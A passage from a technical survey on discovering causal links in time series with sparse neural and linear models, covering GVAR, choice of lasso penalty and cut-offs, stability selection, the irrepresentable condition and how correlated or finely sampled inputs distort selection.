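$$\hat x^{\,i}_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_j \theta^{k}_{ij}(x_{t-k})\,x^{\,j}_{t-k},$$

where the coefficient $\theta^k_{ij}$ depends on the values of all the series at lag $k$. One penalty pushes the coefficients towards zero and another discourages them from changing quickly over time. If the second penalty is strong enough, the coefficients become constant and the model is linear.

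They score a link by taking the median size of its coefficient over time at each lag, then using the largest of these medians. To set the threshold, they train a second model on the series run backwards, where true links should reverse direction, and pick the value at which the two graphs agree best. The mathematical justification for time reversal covers only linear systems, and they call their procedure heuristic.

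Marcinkevičs and Vogt tested how well the methods recovered the signs of effects in a simulation where prey increase the number of predators and predators reduce the number of prey. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true links found and the share of absent links correctly left out. Guessing gives 0.5. GVAR scored 0.932 on positive effects and 0.999 on negative ones. The signs of the averaged input weights in Tank and colleagues' feed-forward networks scored 0.889 and 0.846, which surprised Marcinkevičs and Vogt. In the recurrent networks, the signs scored only 0.491 and 0.604.

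The cut-off made more difference than the ranking. In the more chaotic Lorenz system, the feed-forward networks ranked links slightly better than GVAR, with an AUROC of 0.979 against 0.970. But treating every non-zero column as a link classified only 68% of the possible links correctly, compared with 95% for GVAR. An empty graph would have been right for 84% of them, because that share of the possible links doesn't exist.

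GVAR's coefficients look like regression coefficients, but they are harder to interpret. For $x^2$ the coefficient is $x$, while the slope is $2x$. They also aren't unique. If two series at the same lag affect a third through the product $x_1x_2$, the model can write it as

$$x_2 \cdot x_1 + 0 \cdot x_2 \qquad\text{or as}\qquad 0 \cdot x_1 + x_1 \cdot x_2.$$

In the first version, the coefficient of $x_2$ is always zero, but the prediction still depends on $x_2$ through the coefficient of $x_1$. So a zero coefficient, unlike a zero input column, doesn't prove independence. GVAR is based on self-explaining networks, which had a penalty that kept the coefficients close to the slopes. GVAR replaces that penalty with the one on changes over time.

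Later comparisons found GVAR accurate but limited in the kinds of dependence it can represent. Suryadi and colleagues simulated a pair of series in which one value depends on a product of values at lags 1 and 10. GVAR adds separate terms for each lag, so it can't represent that product. Its area under the precision–recall curve for finding the right series at the right lag was 0.765, compared with 0.979 for column norms and 1.000 for the Jacobian. On predator–prey data, GVAR and the Jacobian both got every sign right.

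## Choosing the regularisation strength and the cut-off

The links that a network reports depend on the regularisation strength λ as well as on the data. A linear model with uncorrelated inputs shows how, because we can work out each weight on its own. Scale every input to a standard deviation of 1, and minimise half the mean squared error plus $\lambda\sum_j|a_j|$. If an input has the weight $\hat a$ without a penalty (its least-squares weight), its weight with the penalty is the $a$ that minimises

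$$\tfrac12(a - \hat a)^2 + \lambda|a|.$$

The solution is λ closer to zero than $\hat a$, or zero if $\hat a$ is within λ of zero. This is the proximal step for a single weight. Suppose three inputs all affect the target and have least-squares weights of 2.0, 0.6 and 0.25.

| Least-squares weight | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
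| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0.3 the weakest true link vanishes, the middle one loses half its weight and the strongest loses 15%. The λ path is the sequence of solutions from λ = 0 to the value that removes every link. A link leaves the path when λ reaches the link's least-squares weight. If an irrelevant input has a least-squares weight of 0.28 in the sample, it leaves after the true link at 0.25, and no λ selects exactly the right three inputs.

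Values of λ from different papers are not comparable unless the objectives match. With 500 time points, λ = 0.3 on the average error is the same penalty as λ = 150 on the summed error.

### Two values of λ on a system with known links

Tank and colleagues show the same effect in a network. They simulated ten series from a linear system in which each series depends on itself and two others at lags 1 to 3, then trained component-wise networks with the hierarchical penalty and a maximum lag of 5. For the target series they show, λ = 0.01 gave some false links and kept lags that were too long for a few inputs. At λ = 0.037, the links were right and the lags were almost perfect. Larger values weakened the connections at long lags.

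The two values differ by a factor of less than four, and only the known answer shows that 0.037 is the better one. The AUROC doesn't help with this choice, because it depends only on the order in which the links disappear as λ rises. Suppose two true links disappear at λ = 0.6 and 0.25, and two false ones at 0.1 and 0.05. The AUROC is a perfect 1, but only a λ between 0.1 and 0.25 gives the right graph. If all four numbers were ten times larger, the AUROC would still be 1, but every λ in that interval would be too small to remove the false links. This is one reason why component-wise networks could rank the links of the chaotic Lorenz system so well and still classify many of them wrongly.

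### Why the best λ for prediction keeps irrelevant inputs

The usual way to choose λ is to train at several values and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data. Cross-validation does this over several splits of the data and averages the errors. This is sensible for prediction, but it usually gives a λ too small for finding links.

To see why, add 100 irrelevant inputs to the three true ones, and suppose there are 400 observations and the noise in the target has a standard deviation of 2. Each least-squares weight then has a random error with a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt{400} = 0.1$. For uncorrelated inputs we can calculate what the lasso does on average:

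| λ | Expected squared error on new data | Irrelevant inputs kept, out of 100 | Chance of keeping the true link of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.21 | 32 | 93% |
| 0.16 | 4.14 | 11 | 82% |
| 0.20 | 4.15 | 5 | 69% |
| 0.30 | 4.26 | 0.3 | 31% |

The best λ for prediction is about 0.16, and it keeps about 11 irrelevant inputs. They do little harm to the predictions, because an input that only just passes the threshold gets a tiny weight. Raising λ to 0.3 removes nearly all of them, which lowers the squared error by about 0.035. But it also shrinks the two stronger weights by a further 0.14 each, which raises the error by about 0.13. In the lasso, λ controls both which inputs are removed and how much the remaining weights shrink, and for prediction the shrinkage matters more.

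More data doesn't solve this. With 100 times as many observations, the random errors fall to 0.01 and the best λ for prediction falls to about 0.016, which still keeps about 11 irrelevant inputs. A λ of 0.05 would remove practically all of them and keep all three true links, but cross-validation selects λ for prediction, so it wouldn't favour this value.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, proved a general result of this kind. In their example, all variables are independent except for one correlated pair, and the number of variables grows with the number of observations, $n$. Even with the λ that truly predicts best on new data, the probability that the lasso selects the wrong inputs for a member of the pair tends to 1. With a larger λ, the lasso can select the right ones. Their conditions for this include a λ that shrinks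 more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$, so that it eventually exceeds the chance weights, which shrink at that rate. They also cite a result by Shao that cross-validation can select inputs consistently, under certain conditions on the size of the validation set, when the penalty counts non-zero weights and doesn't shrink them.

Cross-validation can also select irrelevant inputs when the data are real measurements. In a later paper, *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) used 115 samples of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, each with measurements of the activity of 4,088 genes and the rate of vitamin B2 production. They left six promising genes unchanged and shuffled the values of the other 4,082 across the samples, which made those genes irrelevant to vitamin B2 production. The model chosen by cross-validation included 14 of the shuffled genes.

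Dinh and Ho's simulations with networks fit the same pattern. When they tuned λ for prediction, their plain group lasso kept irrelevant inputs in nearly every run. In their theory, the λ of the first training pass shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, again more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. This rate describes how λ should change as data accumulate, but it doesn't give a value for any particular data set.

### False links that shrinkage creates

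A larger λ is only a partial remedy, because shrinkage can itself produce false links. In *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015) simulated a problem that should be easy, with 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent inputs. The true weight was 4 for 200 of the inputs and zero for the rest, and the noise had a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary least squares solves this problem almost perfectly, since the 200 largest estimated weights belong to the 200 relevant inputs.

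The lasso did much worse. In 100 simulations, it selected about 32 relevant inputs on average before the first irrelevant one, and it always selected an irrelevant input before it had found 44% of the 200 relevant ones. By the time it had found all 200, it had also selected between 22 and 54 irrelevant inputs.

Su and colleagues call the cause shrinkage noise. Suppose λ has shrunk each of the 200 relevant weights from 4 to 2. The model then leaves 2 units of every relevant input unexplained in the target. Together these have a standard deviation of about $2\sqrt{200} \approx 28$, while the real noise has a standard deviation of 1. Each irrelevant input correlates slightly with this leftover signal by chance. The resulting chance weights have a standard deviation of about $28/\sqrt{1010} \approx 0.9$, compared with 0.03 from the real noise alone. On this rough calculation, about 20 of the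 800 irrelevant inputs exceed the threshold of 2 and enter the model.

Su and colleagues prove that when a fixed share of the inputs is relevant and the data grow, no choice of λ gives the lasso both few false links and few missing ones, even with no noise in the target. The problem is milder when relevant inputs are rare. With 250 observations and only 18 relevant inputs out of 1,000, false links still made up 13.4% of the selection on average when the lasso had found all 18. Ranking inputs by their separate correlations with the target has the same weakness, because the effects of the other relevant inputs act as noise.

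The proof covers linear models with independent inputs. It is less clear how far the result carries over to networks, because larger weights in later layers can undo some of the shrinkage. But a network whose weights can't compensate this way should have the same difficulty, especially if many inputs matter.

### SCAD and MCP

The lasso charges the same price for each additional unit of weight, however large the weight already is. Two well-known alternatives, SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation) and MCP (minimax concave penalty), charge less as the weight grows and nothing beyond a certain size. They can therefore set small weights to zero without shrinking large ones. For the three uncorrelated inputs, with λ = 0.3 and common settings of the two penalties, the weights are:

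| Least-squares weight | Lasso | SCAD | MCP | Cut-off of 0.3 without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four methods miss the weak true link. SCAD and MCP remove the bias in strong weights, but they can't make a weak link easier to tell from chance.

Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, compared the penalties on NOTEARS and GOLEM, two methods that fit a linear equation for every variable and steer the fit towards a graph without cycles. They simulated graphs of 15 and 50 variables with one, two or four links per variable, and between 100 and 6,400 samples. In most settings, SCAD and MCP performed about equally well, and both recovered the graph noticeably better than the lasso. Their advantage was largest in graphs with many links. Shrinkage noise would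 produce this pattern, because it grows with the number of relevant inputs.

The price is that SCAD and MCP make the objective non-convex, so training may stop at a poor local minimum. This is a serious drawback for linear regression, where the lasso has no such minima. It counts for less in a network, as van Cutsem, Sardy and Ma (2024), in *Validation-Free Sparse Learning*, point out, because a network's prediction error is non-convex already. They propose a penalty with a similar effect and a simpler formula,

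$$\lambda\sum_j \frac{|\theta_j|}{1 + |\theta_j|^{1-\nu}},$$

where the $\theta_j$ are the first-layer weights. At $\nu = 1$ this is the lasso with half the strength. At $\nu = 0.1$, the value they use, a weight of 2 costs about 0.70λ and a weight of 10 only 1.12λ.

Retraining without a penalty on the selected inputs also removes the shrinkage. But this happens after selection, so any false links caused by shrinkage noise remain.

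### Setting λ from pure noise

To keep irrelevant inputs out, we can choose λ by considering the case where every input is irrelevant. *Quantile universal threshold for model selection* (2015) gives a rule that calculates λ from the user's chosen probability of removing every input in that case. In the example with chance weights of standard deviation 0.1, a λ of 0.35 has a 95% chance of removing all of 100 irrelevant inputs, but it would also remove the true link of 0.25 about 84% of the time.

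Van Cutsem and colleagues extend the rule to networks. They first scale the incoming weights of every later unit to length 1, so that later layers can't compensate for smaller input weights and a fixed λ has a fixed effect. The method can then select λ without a validation set or repeated training.

Many researchers still choose λ by trying a few values. *Sparse Additive Model Pruning for Order-Based Causal Structure Learning* (2026) varied λ from 0.1 to 0.3. The smallest value, 0.1, usually gave the best structural Hamming distance and recovered the most true links, though it often produced more false ones too. With 1,000 samples, 0.1 was often worse than the larger values, which the paper attributes to overfitting. In the other settings, a value below 0.1 might have done better, but the paper tested none. It leaves automatic tuning to future work.

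### Stability selection

Stability selection, the method that Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2008, makes the exact value of λ less important. It consists of four steps:

1. Draw a random half of the observations.
2. Run the selection method on that half for each λ in a chosen range, and record which inputs it selects.
3. Repeat this for about 100 random halves, and compute the share of halves in which each input got in at each λ.
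4. Keep the inputs whose highest share over all the λ values reaches a threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

On the vitamin data, this ranked four of the six unshuffled genes ahead of every shuffled one, whereas only three stood out on the ordinary λ path. A variant that also multiplies each input's penalty by a random factor in every run ranked all six ahead of the shuffled genes. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that this variant can find the right inputs under weaker conditions on the correlations between inputs than the lasso requires.

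The method also comes with a bound on the number of false selections. If each half yields $q$ inputs on average out of $p$, counting every input that gets in at any λ in the range, then

$$\text{expected number of false selections} \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}.$$

The proof is easiest to follow in Shah and Samworth's *Variable selection with error control* (2011), where the data are split into pairs of halves with no observations in common. Suppose all irrelevant inputs are equally likely to be selected, and the method is no worse than random guessing. Then an irrelevant input has a chance of at most $q/p$ of being selected in each half. Because the two halves are independent, its chance of being selected in both is at most $(q/p)^2$. To be selected in a share $\pi$ of all the halves, it must be selected in both halves of at least a share $2\pi - 1$ of the pairs. By Markov's inequality,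 the chance of this is at most $(q/p)^2/(2\pi - 1)$, and summing over at most $p$ irrelevant inputs gives the bound.

In the earlier example with 103 inputs, each half contains 200 observations, so the chance weights have a standard deviation of 0.14. At λ = 0.3, the lasso selects the strongest input in every half and, on average, the middle one in 98% of halves, the weak one in 36% and each irrelevant one in about 3%. This makes $q$ about 5.7. The bound is then 0.4 false selections with π = 0.9 and 1.6 with π = 0.6.

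The bound is most useful when there are thousands of candidates and few true links. For the 4,088 genes with π = 0.9, $q$ can be as large as 57 while the expected number of false selections stays below 1. For the Lorenz system, which has 400 possible links and 80 true ones, $q$ can be at most about 18 under the same conditions. At most 20 links can then reach a share of 0.9, so the result would miss at least 60 of the true ones.

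The assumption that irrelevant inputs are all equally likely to be selected is strong, as Meinshausen and Bühlmann acknowledge, although the bound held up well in their tests on real data. Shah and Samworth avoid this assumption by bounding the number of inputs that the method keeps despite their low chance of being selected on a random half of the data. With 1,000 inputs, 50 selections per half and π = 0.6, the average input has a 5% chance of being selected on a half. Stability selection then keeps on average at most a quarter as many inputs with below-average chances as a single run on half the data does.

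Stability selection removes inputs that the method selects by accident in a particular sample, but it keeps inputs that the method selects repeatedly for a bad reason. In a recording without respiration, for example, the method would select the non-causal link from heart rate to blood pressure close to 100% of the time.

The share of half-samples in which each input is selected can also hide how much the whole set of selected inputs varies. *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications* (2024) therefore measures how well the full sets agree across the half-samples, and identifies the inputs that belong to highly stable results.

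One practical problem with using the method on networks is the time it takes. For the linear lasso with more inputs than observations, fitting the model to 100 halves of the data takes about three times as much computation as ten-fold cross-validation. With 20 component-wise networks, 100 halves and ten values of λ, a researcher would have to train 20,000 networks. Using a single λ reduces this to 2,000, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that a single value works well if it is small enough to keep all the relevant inputs along with some irrelevant ones.

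The proofs also assume independent observations, but neighbouring points in a time series are related. If the data consist of many separate recordings, such as the 46 in each DREAM3 gene network, drawing half of the recordings avoids the problem. With one long recording, a researcher can draw long blocks of time, but the bound is then only approximate.

Repeated training on the same data doesn't show how the selection would change with a different sample. Dinh and Ho trained 100 times on the divorce survey, so the differences in their counts reflect only variation from the training procedure. The time-reversal procedure of Marcinkevičs and Vogt also favours a stable result, but it assigns an agreement of zero to a graph with no links, because such a graph would otherwise always count as perfectly stable. The procedure therefore assumes that some links exist and can't be used to test whether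 any do.

### The cut-off of 0.3

Zheng, Aragam and colleagues introduced NOTEARS in *DAGs with NO TEARS* (2018), where they set every edge weight below a fixed cut-off to zero. This reduces false links and removes tiny weights that would otherwise leave cycles in the graph because of limited numerical precision. They describe their cut-off as a "fixed, suboptimal value" and would prefer one that adapts to the data, but later work still often uses a fixed cut-off of 0.3.

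Ng and colleagues tested how much the cut-off matters. They simulated graphs with 15 variables and about 15 links, using either 100 or a million samples, and tried seven cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.6. They also varied the size of the true weights, multiplying the standard range of 0.5 to 2 by five factors from 0.25 to 1.25.

With 100 samples, a cut-off of about 0.3 helped every method tested, because it removed many false links caused by sampling noise, though it also removed some true ones. With a million samples, the same cut-off did harm when the true weights were small, because many of them fell below it. At a factor of 0.25, true weights lie between 0.125 and 0.5, and 47% of them are below 0.3. Even a method that estimated every weight perfectly would then lose about seven of the 15 links, compared with about one at a factor of 0.5.

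A very small cut-off isn't always the answer with a million samples either. These are the structural Hamming distances at a cut-off of 0.05:

| Factor | Range of true weights | True weights below 0.3 | NOTEARS | GOLEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125–0.5 | 47% | 2.10 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 0.25–1 | 7% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.375–1.5 | none | 1.17 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.5–2 | none | 2.73 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.625–2.5 | none | 4.43 | 0.33 |

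GOLEM recovers the graphs almost perfectly, but NOTEARS makes more errors as the weights grow. Sampling noise is negligible with a million samples, so Ng and colleagues suspect that NOTEARS stops at poor local minima. Raising its cut-off to 0.2 or 0.3 reduced the last two distances to 0.43 and 0.80. So a cut-off can also remove optimisation errors, and the right value depends on the method as well as the data.

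The standard simulation has no true weights below 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.3 is well below all of them. Ng and colleagues point out that comparisons with other methods may therefore have been unfair, because choosing 0.3 implicitly uses knowledge of the true weights, which someone with real data doesn't have.

A fixed cut-off is even harder to justify for a network, because a column norm doesn't measure the strength of an effect. A cut-off on the average size of the slopes has a clearer meaning, but the user still has to decide what size of effect matters.

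### A procedure

No rule for choosing the regularisation strength λ or the cut-off is best for every problem, but researchers can report their choices and keep them from depending on the links they hope to find.

1. Scale the inputs and the target. Divide each by its standard deviation in the training data, as Meinshausen and Bühlmann recommended in 2006, so that the selection doesn't depend on units. The target matters too. Recording it in units half as large doubles all the least-squares weights, so the link of 0.25 becomes 0.5 and survives at λ = 0.3. Keep a record of the original scales, because they can contain information about the direction of links. In a network, also penalise or normalise the later layers, so that λ keeps the same meaning throughout training.

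2. Show the whole λ path. Start from a λ that removes every input and go down in small steps, and plot the column norms and the held-out error at each step. Tank and colleagues did part of this with recordings of human movement, where nobody knows the true links. They trained recurrent networks on 54 measurements of joint angles and body positions and drew the resulting graph at several values of λ. Links from the right knee to the left and back were still there in the sparsest graph. A reader can see from such a display which links depend on the choice of λ.

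3. Fix the rule before looking at the links. If a false link would be costly, choose λ from pure noise, or use stability selection with π = 0.9 and a stated limit on the expected number of false selections. If missing a link would be worse, for example because a laboratory will test all the candidates anyway, the λ that predicts best is a reasonable choice. Write down the cut-off too, and repeat the analysis with half and double its value.

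4. Report how often each link gets in. Give the share of random halves for every possible link, including those that fall short of the threshold, along with the number of halves, the range of λ and the average number of selections per half.

In the example with 103 inputs, a report that gives only the final graph would list the two stronger links and leave out the weak one. Reporting the shares as well would show that the weak input was selected in about a third of the halves. That isn't enough to call it a link, because an irrelevant input with the same least-squares weight in the full sample would be selected about as often. But it is a reason to measure the input again with more data.

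## Correlated inputs that carry the same information

More data can show whether a weak input predicts the target, but it may not show which of two similar inputs the target depends on. Suppose a data set records the same temperature twice, as $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the target is that temperature plus noise. A linear model predicts $a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$, which depends only on the sum $a_1 + a_2$. All pairs of weights with the same sum predict equally well, so only the penalty distinguishes them:

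| Weights | Lasso penalty (sum of absolute values) | Ridge penalty (sum of squares) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 and −4 | 9 | 41 |

A ridge penalty splits the weight equally. The lasso is indifferent between all splits in which neither weight is negative.

Without a penalty, the final weights depend on the starting weights. The error has the same slope in both weights, so gradient descent changes them by the same amount at every step and their difference stays constant. Weights that start at 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3, and swapping the starting values swaps the final ones. The same happens to the two input columns of a network. A group lasso doesn't determine how the weight is split between the columns, because its penalty is the same for every split in which they point in the same direction.

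The adaptive group lasso can turn this accidental split into an exact zero for one of the copies. If the first training pass ends with norms of 0.7 for $x_1$ and 0.3 for $x_2$, the second pass penalizes each unit of norm by 2.0 for $x_1$ and 11.1 for $x_2$. The penalty is then smallest when $x_1$ gets all the weight and $x_2$ gets none.

A zero weight therefore does not show that an input is unrelated to the target, since $x_2$ here is exactly as informative as $x_1$. The non-zero weight on $x_1$ does not show conditional dependence either, because $x_1$ adds nothing once $x_2$ is known.

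Near copies behave almost the same way. If two standardised inputs have correlation $\rho$, the chance error in each least-squares weight has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n(1 - \rho^2)}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $n$ the number of observations. With $\sigma = 2$ and $n = 400$, this is 0.1 for uncorrelated inputs and 0.71 for $\rho = 0.99$. The error in the sum of the two weights is still only 0.1. So the data determine the total well and the split badly. As *Accept-Reject Lasso* (2025) points out, this works against stability selection, because two near copies that each get in about half the time can both miss a threshold of 0.6.

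### The irrepresentable condition

With exact copies, no method could do better. But the lasso can also choose wrongly when the data are sufficient to identify the right inputs. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, give an example with three inputs. Let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $e$ be independent with variance 1, and let

$$x_3 = \tfrac23x_1 + \tfrac23x_2 + \tfrac13e, \qquad y = \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2 + \varepsilon.$$

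The third input also has variance 1, and it has no effect on $y$. Ordinary least squares with enough data would give it a weight close to zero. The lasso, minimising half the mean squared error plus $\lambda\sum_j|a_j|$, gives these weights for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ with unlimited data:

| λ | $\beta_1 = 2$, $\beta_2 = 3$ | $\beta_1 = -2$, $\beta_2 = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.7, 2.7, 0.3 | −1.9, 2.9, 0 |
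| 0.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | −1.5, 2.5, 0 |
| 1 | 0, 0.8, 1.8 | −1.0, 2.0, 0 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0.33 | 0, 0, 0 |

With coefficients 2 and 3, the lasso does not select exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$ at any λ. As λ falls from a high value, $x_3$ is the first input to get a nonzero weight, and it keeps one at every smaller positive λ. Zhao and Yu saw the same result in a simulation with 1,000 observations. With coefficients −2 and 3, the lasso never selects $x_3$.

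To see why, suppose $x_3$ has zero weight. The lasso then shrinks the weights of $x_1$ and $x_2$ to $2 - \lambda$ and $3 - \lambda$, which leaves $\lambda x_1 + \lambda x_2$ unexplained. The covariance of $x_3$ with this remainder is

$$\tfrac23\lambda + \tfrac23\lambda = \tfrac43\lambda.$$

An input gets a non-zero weight when its covariance with the remainder exceeds λ, so $x_3$ enters. One unit of weight on $x_3$ contributes as much of $x_1$ and $x_2$ as two-thirds of a unit on each, for which the penalty would be a third larger. If the coefficients are −2 and 3, the remainder is $-\lambda x_1 + \lambda x_2$, which has zero covariance with $x_3$, so $x_3$ stays out.

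The general rule is the irrepresentable condition. Each irrelevant input is regressed on all the relevant ones, and each coefficient is multiplied by the sign of that relevant input's true weight. For every irrelevant input, the sum of these products must have an absolute value below 1. In the example, the sum is $\tfrac43$ for true weights 2 and 3, and 0 for −2 and 3. Zhao and Yu prove that the condition is almost necessary and sufficient for the lasso to find the right inputs as the data grow. If it fails, neither more data nor a better λ will help.

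Nobody can check the condition directly on real data, because that requires knowing which inputs are relevant and the signs of their effects. It holds if all correlations are small enough, which with five relevant inputs means below $\tfrac19$. Zhao and Yu also drew random correlation matrices for 32 inputs. The condition held for 83% of them when four inputs were relevant, but for only 1.3% when 16 were. In another simulation, the lasso nearly always found the right inputs at some λ when the largest sum was below 0.8, and hardly ever did when it was above 1.3.

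### What is known for networks

The failure comes from shrinkage, so penalties that shrink large weights less can avoid it. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks*, note that SCAD and MCP select the right inputs of a linear model under a weaker condition than the lasso does. An adaptive second pass can also help. With coefficients 2 and 3, a first pass at λ = 0.1 gives weights of 1.7, 2.7 and 0.3. The second pass then applies penalties of 0.35, 0.14 and 11.1 per unit of weight, and the penalty on $x_3$ outweighs the benefit of using it. But a first pass at λ = 1 removes $x_1$, and the second pass can't restore it.

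Dinh and Ho's proof that the adaptive group lasso works for networks doesn't need the irrepresentable condition. Its first-pass λ shrinks as the data grow, which prevents the failure at λ = 1, but the proof doesn't show how much data is needed when inputs are near copies of each other. Dinh and Ho knew of no proof that the plain group lasso selects the right inputs of a network. There is good reason to expect it to fail in Zhao and Yu's example, because a network can also reduce the penalty by replacing parts of two columns with one column for $x_3$.

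Changing the form of the penalty doesn't remove the problem of near copies. Bugata and Drotár (2020), in *Feature Selection Based on a Sparse Neural Network Layer with Normalizing Constraints*, place a linear layer in front of the network and try to make each of its units pass on a single input. The absolute weights into a unit must add up to at most 1, while the unit's output must have a variance of at least 1. Averaging two standardised inputs gives a variance of $\tfrac12(1 + \rho)$, which is below 1 unless they are perfectly correlated. The variance is 0.5 for uncorrelated inputs but 0.995 for a correlation of 0.99. Since training only penalises the shortfall, a unit that averages two nearly identical inputs is hardly penalised. Bugata and Drotár remark that one of two fully correlated inputs can be removed without losing information. This is true for prediction, but someone who wants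 to know which input matters would lose one of the two candidates.

### A by-product can get the same weight as a measurement

In the examples so far, a method with enough data could tell relevant inputs from irrelevant ones unless they were exact copies. When the true cause is measured with error, even the best possible prediction also depends on irrelevant inputs that are correlated with that cause.

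Suppose lung damage $y$ depends only on how much a person has smoked, $s$, and take $y = s$ for simplicity. The researcher has no exact record of smoking, but has the answer to a questionnaire, $x_1 = s + e_1$, and a measure of how stained the person's fingers are, $x_2 = s + e_2$. Let $s$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ be independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. Each input then has variance 2, and its covariance with the other input and with the target is 1. The best weights satisfy

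$$2a_1 + a_2 = 1, \qquad a_1 + 2a_2 = 1,$$

so both are $\tfrac13$. Stained fingers, a by-product of smoking, get the same weight as the questionnaire, which is a noisy measurement of it. Because all the variables are Gaussian, the best prediction is linear, so a network can't improve on it and more data wouldn't change the weights.

The weights depend on how precise the inputs are. If the errors have variances $v_1$ and $v_2$, the weight of input $j$ is

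$$a_j = \frac{1/v_j}{1 + 1/v_1 + 1/v_2}.$$

If the staining error has variance $\tfrac14$ and the questionnaire error still has variance 1, the weights are $\tfrac23$ for staining and $\tfrac16$ for the questionnaire. The by-product now gets four times the weight of the measurement. The weight on staining approaches zero only when the questionnaire becomes nearly exact.

Adding inputs of the same kind reduces every weight. With $k$ inputs whose errors all have variance 1, each has a weight of $1/(k + 1)$. The questionnaire has a weight of 0.5 on its own, 0.33 alongside one by-product and 0.09 alongside nine. A fixed cut-off of 0.3 would keep it in the first two analyses but drop it in the last, along with all nine by-products, although those ten inputs together predict lung damage better than the smaller sets do.

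### Time series that nearly copy their own past

Smooth time series produce inputs that are near copies even when every recorded variable is different. Suppose values of a signal one second apart have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation falls by a constant factor per unit of time. If a device samples the signal 100 times a second, neighbouring values have a correlation of $0.5^{0.01} \approx 0.993$. The lagged values of one variable are then near copies. The data determine their total effect much better than they determine the individual weights, so the lag with the largest weight may be far from the true delay.

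Fine sampling also makes real links harder to detect. Over a time step of length $\Delta$, a steady influence moves the target by an amount proportional to $\Delta$, so the variance it explains is proportional to $\Delta^2$, while the variance of the accumulated random noise is proportional to $\Delta$. The ratio of explained variance to noise variance is therefore proportional to $\Delta$, and as $\Delta$ shrinks, the link eventually disappears at a fixed λ. In *Analysis of sampling artifacts on the Granger causality analysis for topology extraction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2014) found that the measured influence fell linearly with $\Delta$ in a simulated circuit of two neurons. It also vanished at certain longer sampling intervals.

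Very coarse sampling is no better. Barnett and Seth (2016) show in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* that Granger causality falls exponentially as the sampling interval grows beyond the delay of the influence. Detection can be best at an intermediate interval, so discarding samples sometimes helps. They recommend choosing the sampling rate based on what is known about the delays in the system.

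A driver and its target also come to resemble each other, because the target keeps a trace of what the driver did earlier. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, calculate the effect for a linear system in which series $u$ drives series $v$:

$$v_{t+1} = av_t + cu_t + \text{noise}.$$

Leaving out $u$ raises the variance of the prediction error by

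$$c^2\operatorname{Var}(u)\,(1 - \rho^2),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $u_t$ and $v_t$. At $\rho = 0.9$, only 19% of the driver's contribution remains, because the present value of $v$ already supplies the rest. The correct weight is still $c$, but a penalty now removes it more easily.

Adding further series to the model can only reduce this gain. Cattafesta and colleagues studied brain scans of ten people at rest, with each brain divided into 80 regions. They found that Granger causality was on average 39% below the response implied by the fitted coefficients when the model included only the two regions concerned, and 73% below when it included all 80.

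Slow series can also create links that don't exist. Two independent series that both drift slowly will often drift in the same direction by chance. Tonini, Chiaromonte and Giovannelli (2024), in *ARMAr-LASSO*, give a formula for series in which each value is $\phi$ times the last plus fresh noise. In a long sample of $T$ points, the correlation between two such independent series has a standard deviation of about

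$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\cdot\frac{1 + \phi^2}{1 - \phi^2}}.$$

For $T = 250$ this is 0.06 when $\phi = 0$ and 0.28 when $\phi = 0.95$. In the second case, the 250 points are equivalent to only about 13 independent observations. Tonini and colleagues then simulated a target that depended on 10 of 20 independent series. As $\phi$ rose, the lasso selected more irrelevant series but about the same number of relevant ones.

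One remedy is to predict each input from its own past and give the lasso only the prediction errors, along with past values of the target. These errors are not autocorrelated, so they rarely correlate by chance. But they may explain only a small part of the target's variance, and the target's own past has to account for much of the rest.

Rhythms cause similar errors in analyses of living neurons. Kispersky, Gutierrez and Marder (2011), in *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality*, analysed recordings from a small circuit of crab neurons whose wiring is known. Because the circuit oscillates strongly, the analysis indicated a link where there is no anatomical connection.

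Preparing the data can add artificial copies too. Researchers often put signals with different sampling rates on one time grid by interpolating the slow ones, which means filling in values between samples. Each filled-in value depends on the later sample, so it contains information from the future. Alexandre and Finc (2026), in *Directed Brain–Body Graphs Across Timescales*, tested this on 64 simulated recordings in which breathing drives heart rate after half a second. When they interpolated every signal to 50 values a second, their linear method reported the reverse link, from heart rate to breathing, in all 64. When they used each signal's own samples, it did so in 4%. The reverse link probably appears because the interpolated heart rate already contains part of the next beat, which reflects breathing that hasn't happened yet.

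### Selection accuracy as correlation rises

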